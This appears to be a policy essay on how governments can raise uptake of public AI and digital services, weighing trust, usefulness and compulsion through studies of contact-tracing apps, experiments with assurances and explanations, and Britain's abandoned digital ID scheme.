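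Developers can change some of what makes people accept AI. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and identified the system's capability, role and range of expertise as important influences on acceptance. They also found that people were slightly reluctant to accept AI in place of a person, and that this reluctance was shrinking.

### When trust should matter most

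If trust is a willingness to take a risk, it should matter most when an app's benefit is moderate. Suppose people use an app if its benefit exceeds its expected harm, which is 1 for the nuisance plus 10 times the chance they assign to misuse of their data. The expected harm is 2 for a trusting person who puts that chance at 10% and 6 for a distrustful person who puts it at 50%, so they decide differently only when the benefit is between 2 and 6.

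| What the app offers | Benefit | Trusting person | Distrustful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that seem pointless | 1 | Does not use it | Does not use it |
| Warnings that seem fairly useful | 4 | Uses it | Does not use it |
| A handy way to carry a required certificate | 8 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Entry to shops and workplaces | 20 | Uses it | Uses it |

Trust changes the decision only in the second row. The numbers are invented, but the pattern roughly fits the cases. Many French students saw no point in StopCovid, whatever they thought of the state, while the health pass and Singapore's entry rule gave even wary people a strong reason to join. Trust probably matters more when the benefits are uncertain, because people who cannot judge whether an app works may rely on what the government says.

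There is little direct evidence for this pattern. Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled 1,935 samples covering 737,112 users, but left out voluntariness because most studies do not report it. *Voluntary Use of Information Technology* (2017), a review of research on the subject, found inconsistent results and distinguishes intended from perceived voluntariness. India's app, for example, would not have felt optional to an office worker whose employer insisted on it.

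In the Singapore hospital survey, people who worried about their data were still less likely to use TraceTogether only months before the entry rule took effect. In the five-country survey by Altmann and colleagues, trust mattered more for an app that phone companies installed automatically than for one that people chose. Owners could delete the automatically installed app, so mild pressure that people can easily avoid may increase the importance of trust, while a strict access condition reduces it.

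### Keeping the app on and reporting a test

Once people have been let in, requiring the app for entry gives them no reason to keep tracing on. The benefit of keeping it on is then the kind shown in the top two rows of the table, and trust may matter again.

The benefits that users notice may also affect whether they use an app. In *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing*, Fast and Schnurr explain that the German app worked in the background, so the students they had paid had little chance to form a habit or see that the app helped.

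People who chose to install an app were generally willing to report a positive test. *Sociodemographic characteristics determine download and use of a Corona contact tracing app* reports that in a German survey, 92.3% of those who had downloaded the national app said they would upload a positive result, compared with 48.0% of those who could have downloaded it but had not. These figures measure only intentions. In France, the health ministry estimated that 38% of infected users actually reported their result.

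*Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time* found much higher reporting among 243 infected people in Zurich who used SwissCovid. Health authorities had given 224 of them the code they needed to warn others, and 215 of those said they had entered it. The most common reasons for not entering it were that the code did not work or came too late, and nobody mentioned distrust. But the participants were probably unusually cooperative, since they had joined a research study and 62% of the infected people in it used the app, far more than in the country as a whole.

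The German figures suggest how compulsion might affect reporting. If a rule doubled uptake from 40% to 80% by bringing in people like the non-downloaders, the share of users willing to report would fall from 92% to about 70%. If people mixed at random and everyone kept tracing switched on, the share of encounters the system could act on would still triple, from about 15% to 45%, because the increase in users would outweigh the drop in willingness to report.

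Some people fail to report their results for reasons unrelated to trust. An evaluation of the Dutch app, *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App*, found that users and health service staff did not understand how it worked, so some users never started sharing their results or gave up partway.

### Isolating after an alert

The Dutch evaluation also found that most participants thought many alerts were wrong, which undermined their trust in the app. In Britain, people interviewed for *Exploring individual's public trust in the NHS Test and Trace System* wanted to know where they had been exposed, for how long and at what distance, so they could check a request to isolate. But an app that recorded no locations could not show where they had been exposed.

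Few studies measured whether people followed the app's instructions. Dowthwaite and colleagues asked 207 people how far they had followed official advice. These people had been told to isolate, had been infected, or had lived with someone who was infected. The average answer was "very much", but the question covered advice from any source, and people may overstate how well they complied.

The largest study of trust and preventive health behaviour is the PsyCorona survey. In *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 23,733 people in 23 countries, collected in April and May 2020. They compared trust in the government's handling of the pandemic with three precautions: washing hands, avoiding crowds and self-quarantine.

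Han and colleagues ran the analysis in 75 ways, using different measures and adjusting for different characteristics. People who trusted the government more took more precautions in every version, but the link was modest, with a median standardised effect of 0.173. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56% of the more trusting half would take more precautions than the typical person, compared with 44% of the less trusting half. The effect was 0.156 for self-quarantine, and 0.115 for all three precautions after the fullest adjustment. That adjustment included whether people thought the government was well organised, which may be a reason for trusting it, so 0.115 could be too low.

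Two of the three trust questions were about the country's ability to fight the virus or its economic effects, so they came close to measuring perceived efficacy. With only the direct question about trust in the government, the median effect fell to 0.123. At the national level, average trust had no clear relationship with average precautions.

Unlike Goldfinch and Taplin, Han and colleagues found that trusting people followed health advice slightly more in general. This broader willingness to follow advice may explain part of the link between trust and app use.

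Trust may matter more as people grow tired of precautions. Han and colleagues also followed 7,785 people who completed at least one later survey, some of them from outside the main sample. People took fewer precautions over the following months, but the decline was slower among those who had trusted the government at the start. The difference was small, and statistically significant in the middle-income countries but not in the high-income ones, where most research on contact-tracing apps took place.

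## What follows for strategies built on trust

Of the four influences on uptake, governments can act directly on trust, usefulness and compulsion. Official strategies put trust first, and governments try to build it mostly through assurances about how they will use AI. In experiments, such general assurances have little effect. Explaining a particular decision to the person it affects seems to work better.

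### Principles, registers, consultations and laws

Governments use four main kinds of measure to build trust in their AI systems:

- Ethics principles and labels. An expert group set up by the European Commission wants AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven principles, including privacy, fairness and human oversight. A label condenses facts about a system and its data into a few lines, like the nutrition table on a food packet.
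- Public registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish lists of the algorithms they use. Canada's federal government released a register of 409 AI systems in November 2025.
- Public engagement. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss the future of AI in the EU. Australia, Colombia and the United States have invited written comments on AI policy.
- Legal safeguards. Since 2019 Canada has required federal agencies to assess the likely impact of automated decision systems. In 2024 Spain banned automated decisions without human oversight in its courts.

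A large survey seems to support this approach. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people in its member countries were that government AI would achieve six things, such as better services, lower costs and fair treatment. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies well were, on average, confident about 0.75 more of the six than similar people who did not, the largest gap for any opinion about government. But both answers came from the same questionnaire, and expecting good regulation of AI is close to expecting good use of it. People who trusted government more were also more optimistic about its AI, but optimism was no higher in countries with more trust.

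Some of the measures are also weaker in practice than they sound. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in the Canadian register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries contained little about how staff use the tools, what training they receive or how they handle uncertain results. The paper calls this "visibility without contestability", because a citizen can learn that a system exists but not how to challenge it. *Algorithm Registers*, based on interviews with 27 developers and users of similar registers in the Netherlands, found that public bodies are selective about what they disclose.

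Consultations have a similar problem. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined the Australian, Colombian and American calls for comment and found no real dialogue between officials and citizens. The governments did too little to publicise the calls and to give people the information they needed to reply. Aaronson and Moreno think the process is unlikely to build trust, but they did not measure trust.

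### Experiments with general assurances

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest's *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* reports the most direct test of ethics principles, two survey experiments in Belgium about three hypothetical federal projects. One would spot potholes, another would predict tax fraud, and the third would follow crowds through their mobile phones so that ambulances could be in the right place. All participants also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy, data security and the difficulty of understanding AI decisions.

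The researchers then randomly assigned people to groups that read different assurances. In the first experiment, with 12 groups, the assurances included supervision by independent data lawyers, decisions that officials could fully explain, and limits on where the data came from. In the second, with eight groups, the government promised that civil servants would review every outcome, check projects for discrimination and log all access to the data.

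The groups hardly differed in their trust, support for the policy or willingness to give data. The promises about fairness and secure data may have had a small positive effect, but further analysis did not confirm this. Existing attitudes mattered more. People who worried about privacy scored lower on all three outcomes, and those who trusted the government were more willing to give it data. Biały and colleagues report the same conclusion in their review, which covers the version published in 2023.

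This is good evidence against expecting much from an ethics statement. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves, because participants read a promise about an imaginary project and never dealt with a lawyer or a reviewer. The promise also came from the government, so people who distrusted the government had little reason to believe the promise. The German videos about the contact-tracing app had the same limitation.

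Interviews by the same Belgian team suggest another way safeguards could matter. Officials thought they could earn trust project by project, but campaign groups judged new projects by past scandals and paid little attention to each one's safeguards. If the public thinks similarly, the main benefit of safeguards is preventing scandals, and an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot detect that benefit.

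A government can raise trust slightly by explaining its reasons for using AI. In an online experiment in Japan (Aoki, 2020), people said they would trust a government chatbot's answers moderately less on parental support than on sorting household waste. Telling them that the chatbot would give quicker and more consistent answers raised trust slightly. The subject of the question mattered more than this message, but the message costs almost nothing, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

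### What people choose when they compare systems

Safeguards have a clearer effect when people compare systems side by side. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary systems that used AI to help process permit applications. Everyone compared five pairs for work visas. Half also compared five pairs for parking permits that left officials little discretion, and the other half compared five pairs for parking permits that left them a lot.

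The table shows how many percentage points the probability of people choosing a system changed by when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
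| Personal data not kept or shared | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Details of the algorithm unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost mattered most, followed by the right of appeal, which mattered two to four times as much as access to details of the algorithm. Human involvement, which many ethics guidelines emphasise, had little effect and did not make people noticeably more tolerant of inaccurate or opaque systems.

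These results may differ from the Belgian ones because the tasks were different. The British participants compared systems in a table of features, which makes a missing right of appeal obvious, whereas the Belgian participants read a few sentences about a single set of projects. Most people who apply for a parking permit never see two systems side by side, so the Belgian experiment is probably closer to how they would respond to an announcement. The British experiment is more useful for deciding which safeguards people care about once they know of them. It cannot show how many people would use any of the systems, because participants had to choose between two AI systems every time.

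Surveys about use also find little effect from assurances. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) reports a survey experiment in Estonia that used descriptions of government chatbots. People's intention to use a chatbot was stronger if they found it useful and trusted technology. It was unrelated to trust in government, how well the chatbot explained itself or how much information it gave. Privacy worries mattered only when the chatbot would carry out a service instead of just giving information, which fits the idea that people need little trust to ask a general question.

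In *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* (2023), Willems, Schmid and colleagues asked 1,048 people whether they would download an app for an AI-driven public service. The amount of personal data the app required made no difference to their answers. If people behave the same way in real life, a government that collects less data will protect its users but won't attract many more of them.

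### Explanations, and honesty about risks

Explanations of individual decisions have done better. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested advice of the kind the Dutch police give people who want to report online fraud. Participants saw an algorithm's recommendation, and some also saw an explanation of it, before deciding whether to file a report. The first experiment had 717 participants and the second had 1,005, according to an early summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021).

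Explanations strengthened people's trust and their willingness to act on the advice. The effect was much the same whether the explanation covered the procedure, the reasons or both, so people may have valued the effort to explain. That would be a fragile basis for trust, since a bad explanation might work as well as a good one. The Dutch police have since used research from the same group to adjust their crime-reporting tool, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*.

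*Explaining why the computer says no* (2023), a related set of experiments, found that explaining a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects varied with the type of decision. Explanations may work better than principles partly because few people wonder whether a system such as a federal pothole detector complies with seven principles, while an explanation answers a question the person has, such as why the system advised against filing a report.

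More openness can also reduce trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how officials or AI could handle tax, welfare and bail decisions. Each person read one description for each type of decision. Some descriptions mentioned only the benefits of AI, while others added a paragraph on one of three risks: that the state would become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

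Describing only the benefits of AI raised average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read about the benefits trusted the government more than about 64% of those who read about human officials. But the same description made people feel they were losing control over government decisions. When the description also mentioned a risk, trust was lower than among people who read about human officials. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and about two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI.

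The risk paragraphs contained no remedies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a government that named a risk and explained what it was doing about it. It also didn't measure whether the effects lasted. Still, it reveals a problem for any strategy that aims to increase trust, because a ministry that judged its messages only by their effect on trust would describe the benefits and leave out the risks.

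Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. Lucau and colleagues cite research by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less in all 13 experiments. These experiments studied disclosure by individuals, and the effect might differ for public bodies. But a government that must tell people about its AI, as the EU's AI Act requires in some cases, should not count on gaining trust by doing so.

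### A label, a dashboard and a real decision

Most of these studies measured opinions or intentions, but a Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026), measured a real choice. The researchers built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming ballot initiatives. After trying it, 205 participants decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train a Swiss open-source AI model. Such conversations can reveal political views, which Swiss law treats as sensitive.

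Some participants saw a label summarising the data and its safeguards, some could set limits on use through a dashboard, some had both and some had neither. Neither feature had a significant effect on donations, and 91.7% of people donated. This doesn't show that labels never work. Each comparison had about 100 people on each side, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and donations could rise by only about 8 points before reaching 100%. People who had agreed to test a civic chatbot were probably also more willing than most to donate.

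People with the dashboard donated at the same rate as people without it, but they felt more in control, and many used it to restrict what researchers could do with their conversations. A government that counted only donations would miss these effects.

### What it takes to make a system more useful

Improving a system is usually a better way to raise uptake than issuing assurances about it, but it is more expensive. The permit experiment allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. For parking permits, which involve little discretion, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% made people 15 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Raising the fee from £10 to £50 made them 10 points less likely to choose it, and raising it to £100 made them 18 points less likely. If these effects add up, people would accept a £50 fee for the more accurate system but not a £100 one.

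Governments can also pay users directly. However, it is unclear whether the one-off payments to German students had a lasting effect, and a government that paid people repeatedly would have to keep checking that they were running the system.

Governments also need evidence that a system is useful. England's contact-tracing app lost users who wanted proof that it worked, and Australia spent millions advertising an app that found hardly any contacts human tracers had missed. A small trial with an agreed measure of success would have been a better use of some of that money. The trial might also have ended the project, and that risk gives ministers who have already promised a launch a reason to avoid trials.

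Adding a popular feature can bring people to a system without getting them to use the part that matters. The French health pass, for example, brought people to the app but did not get them to use contact tracing. Designers should therefore decide which behaviour they want before they choose a feature.

### What compulsion costs

Compulsion can raise uptake quickly, but it burdens people who cannot comply, such as Indians without a smartphone. Singapore avoided this by giving away tokens, so making a mandate fair takes extra money.

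Once everyone has to take part, the data also becomes more valuable for other purposes, such as police investigations in Singapore. People who object to a new use of their data can stop using a voluntary system, but not one they need to enter a supermarket.

Governments may not be free to make an app compulsory, since Google and Apple barred compulsion for any app that used their contact-tracing framework. A government that wanted to keep the option had to build its own Bluetooth software and face the iPhone problems seen in Singapore and Australia. The companies' condition protected many people from compulsion, but they set it without a democratic mandate and could have chosen a different one.

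#### Britain's digital identity plan

Compulsion can also provoke opposition to a system that people might otherwise have accepted. In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, announced a national digital ID scheme to curb illegal migration. People would have kept the ID on their phones, and workers would have needed it to prove their right to work. The scheme raised the same question of whether to require people to use a public technology, though it was not mainly an AI system.

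Nearly 3 million people signed a petition on Parliament's website against the UK's mandatory digital ID plan, the second-largest number on record, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Critics feared that a mandatory ID would make surveillance easier. In January 2026 ministers dropped the compulsory part and said that workers could prove their status in other ways. On 10 June, almost nine months after first announcing the plan, the government said it was bringing in business and civil society leaders to help design the system, according to the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026).

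New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, who was about to replace Starmer, scrapped the scheme five weeks later, in July. His spokesperson said the time and resources would go to more urgent needs, such as the cost of living. SC Media put the projected cost at £1.8 billion over three years.

The digital ID plan's failure does not show how much harm compulsion did, because Starmer was also very unpopular, money was short, and Britain had already abolished an earlier identity card scheme in 2011. But making the ID voluntary did not save it, which suggests that opposition to compulsion can persist after the requirement is dropped. Public engagement also came after people had taken sides. Asking the public which problem a digital ID should solve would have been more useful before ministers announced that workers had to have one.

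Employers in Britain must still check that new staff have the right to work. Burt (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that, by September 2026, certified checks by private companies were close to becoming mandatory and politicians were still debating the design of a government wallet for digital documents. So people may still face compulsory digital checks, though from companies instead of through a national ID.

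### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the aim of increasing trust. In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, she argued that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. Someone who trusts a fraudster would be better off trusting less. In her view, institutions cannot build trust, because it is for other people to give. But they can be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence of this that is simple enough to judge.

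Many people's trust in contact-tracing apps was misplaced. Most Singaporeans believed a promise about tracing data that the law did not support, and many Australians registered for an app that recorded few of their encounters. Some people in England made the opposite mistake and stopped using an app that worked. A campaign to increase trust would have made the first two mistakes more common, while better evidence could have corrected all three.

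Trust that matches a tool's reliability can lead people to use it less. If a public body's staff rely on AI output without checking it, they may need to trust the tools less, or at least know which tasks the tools do badly.

O'Neill's approach does not guarantee uptake, because people do not necessarily see a trustworthy system as trustworthy (*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, 2025). Governments also have no single level of trust to raise. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude from their review in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI differs between systems, people and situations.

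#### Trust as a reserve

Defenders of trust-building can reply that trust is worth having even if it does little for the uptake of any one system. It builds up slowly, and governments rely on it when they need people to accept a decision, give honest information or follow advice in an emergency. Political scientists have found that people with little trust in government are more willing to excuse tax fraud. In the PsyCorona survey, higher early trust in government was associated with a slightly slower decline in precautions.

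On this view, experiments lasting a few minutes are the wrong test. A government might see no benefit this year from publishing an honest register but find that people believe it in the next pandemic. Kleizen and colleagues similarly recommend AI guidelines as a way to prevent breaches of trust and support a long-term "ecosystem of trust", not as a quick fix.

The evidence for this reply is mostly correlational, and no study has followed a government's safeguards for years to see whether trust grew. The reply is still plausible, because people seem to remember large scandals. It also supports much of what O'Neill recommends, since a reserve of trust built on false reassurance would disappear when people found out.

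The two positions differ most when honesty would reduce trust. The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that a government loses trust by describing the risks of its AI. O'Neill would have the government describe them anyway. Someone who wants to preserve existing trust might prefer to wait for a calmer moment. But if the government waits, someone else may reveal the risks first, and in Singapore one parliamentary question was enough to bring them out.

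### Why safeguards do not need to raise uptake

Governments often defend safeguards as a way to win users. This makes the safeguards vulnerable, because an official who reads the Belgian or Swiss results could conclude that the safeguards are a waste of money. The better reason for most safeguards is that they protect people from harm.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the limits of strategies built on trust. According to the OECD, tax authorities used a system that wrongly led them to accuse about 26,000 families of fraud and disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background. The system's uptake was high if measured by claims processed, but these families had not chosen to use it, and more trust would not have helped them. They needed officials who checked the results, a working appeal process and an outside body able to stop the system.

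Safeguards are also necessary when use is voluntary, because many people do not protect themselves. The people surveyed by Willems and colleagues were as willing to download an app that asked for a lot of personal data as one that asked for little. Someone must therefore limit the data on their behalf. Australia's privacy law ensured that the government deleted the app users' data, although it did not lead to high uptake.

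This argument does not justify every safeguard. Governments should judge each one by whether it catches errors, prevents misuse or helps people get a wrong decision changed. A register that nobody can use to challenge a decision protects no one, and a human reviewer who approves whatever the software suggests adds cost but little protection.

### Which strategy suits which system

The right mix depends on whether people choose an AI service, get it by default or have it imposed on them.

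| Kind of system | What should come first | Most useful safeguards | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | A clear benefit and an easy start | Limits on data; explanations of individual answers | Repeat use and problems solved |
| Default | A human alternative that is just as quick | Clear notice that AI is involved | Opt-outs, and errors among different groups |
| Imposed | Evidence of accuracy before launch | Appeals, independent checks and legal limits | Wrong decisions and how long it takes to correct them |

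For a service that people can choose whether to use, such as a government chatbot, usefulness should come first. The Estonian experiment suggests that a general campaign to increase trust in government would do little to increase uptake. Trust becomes more important when the service starts to handle tax or benefit records, so a government should set legal limits on the data before it adds that function. If the service has a network effect, as contact-tracing apps did, incentives may also be worth their cost.

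Uptake of a default service is weak evidence of what people want. The OECD advises governments to keep human and non-digital channels open for people who prefer them. The agency then has to pay for both software and staff, but if many people start asking for a person, it learns early that something has probably gone wrong. An agency that has closed its counter will find out later, when people are angrier.

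For an imposed system, a government has no reason to aim for uptake. The permit experiment suggests that people care most about correct decisions and then about being able to appeal, and both also help protect them. Public support still matters, because voters can end a system they find unfair, but support gained through reassurance alone would not help someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped.

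Systems can also change between voluntary and imposed. Britain's digital ID went from compulsory to voluntary within four months, and a chatbot becomes an imposed system if an agency closes its phone line. A government that expects to close the line should set up appeals and human help while people can still refuse the chatbot. Afterwards, people who distrust it will have to use it, so uptake will rise.
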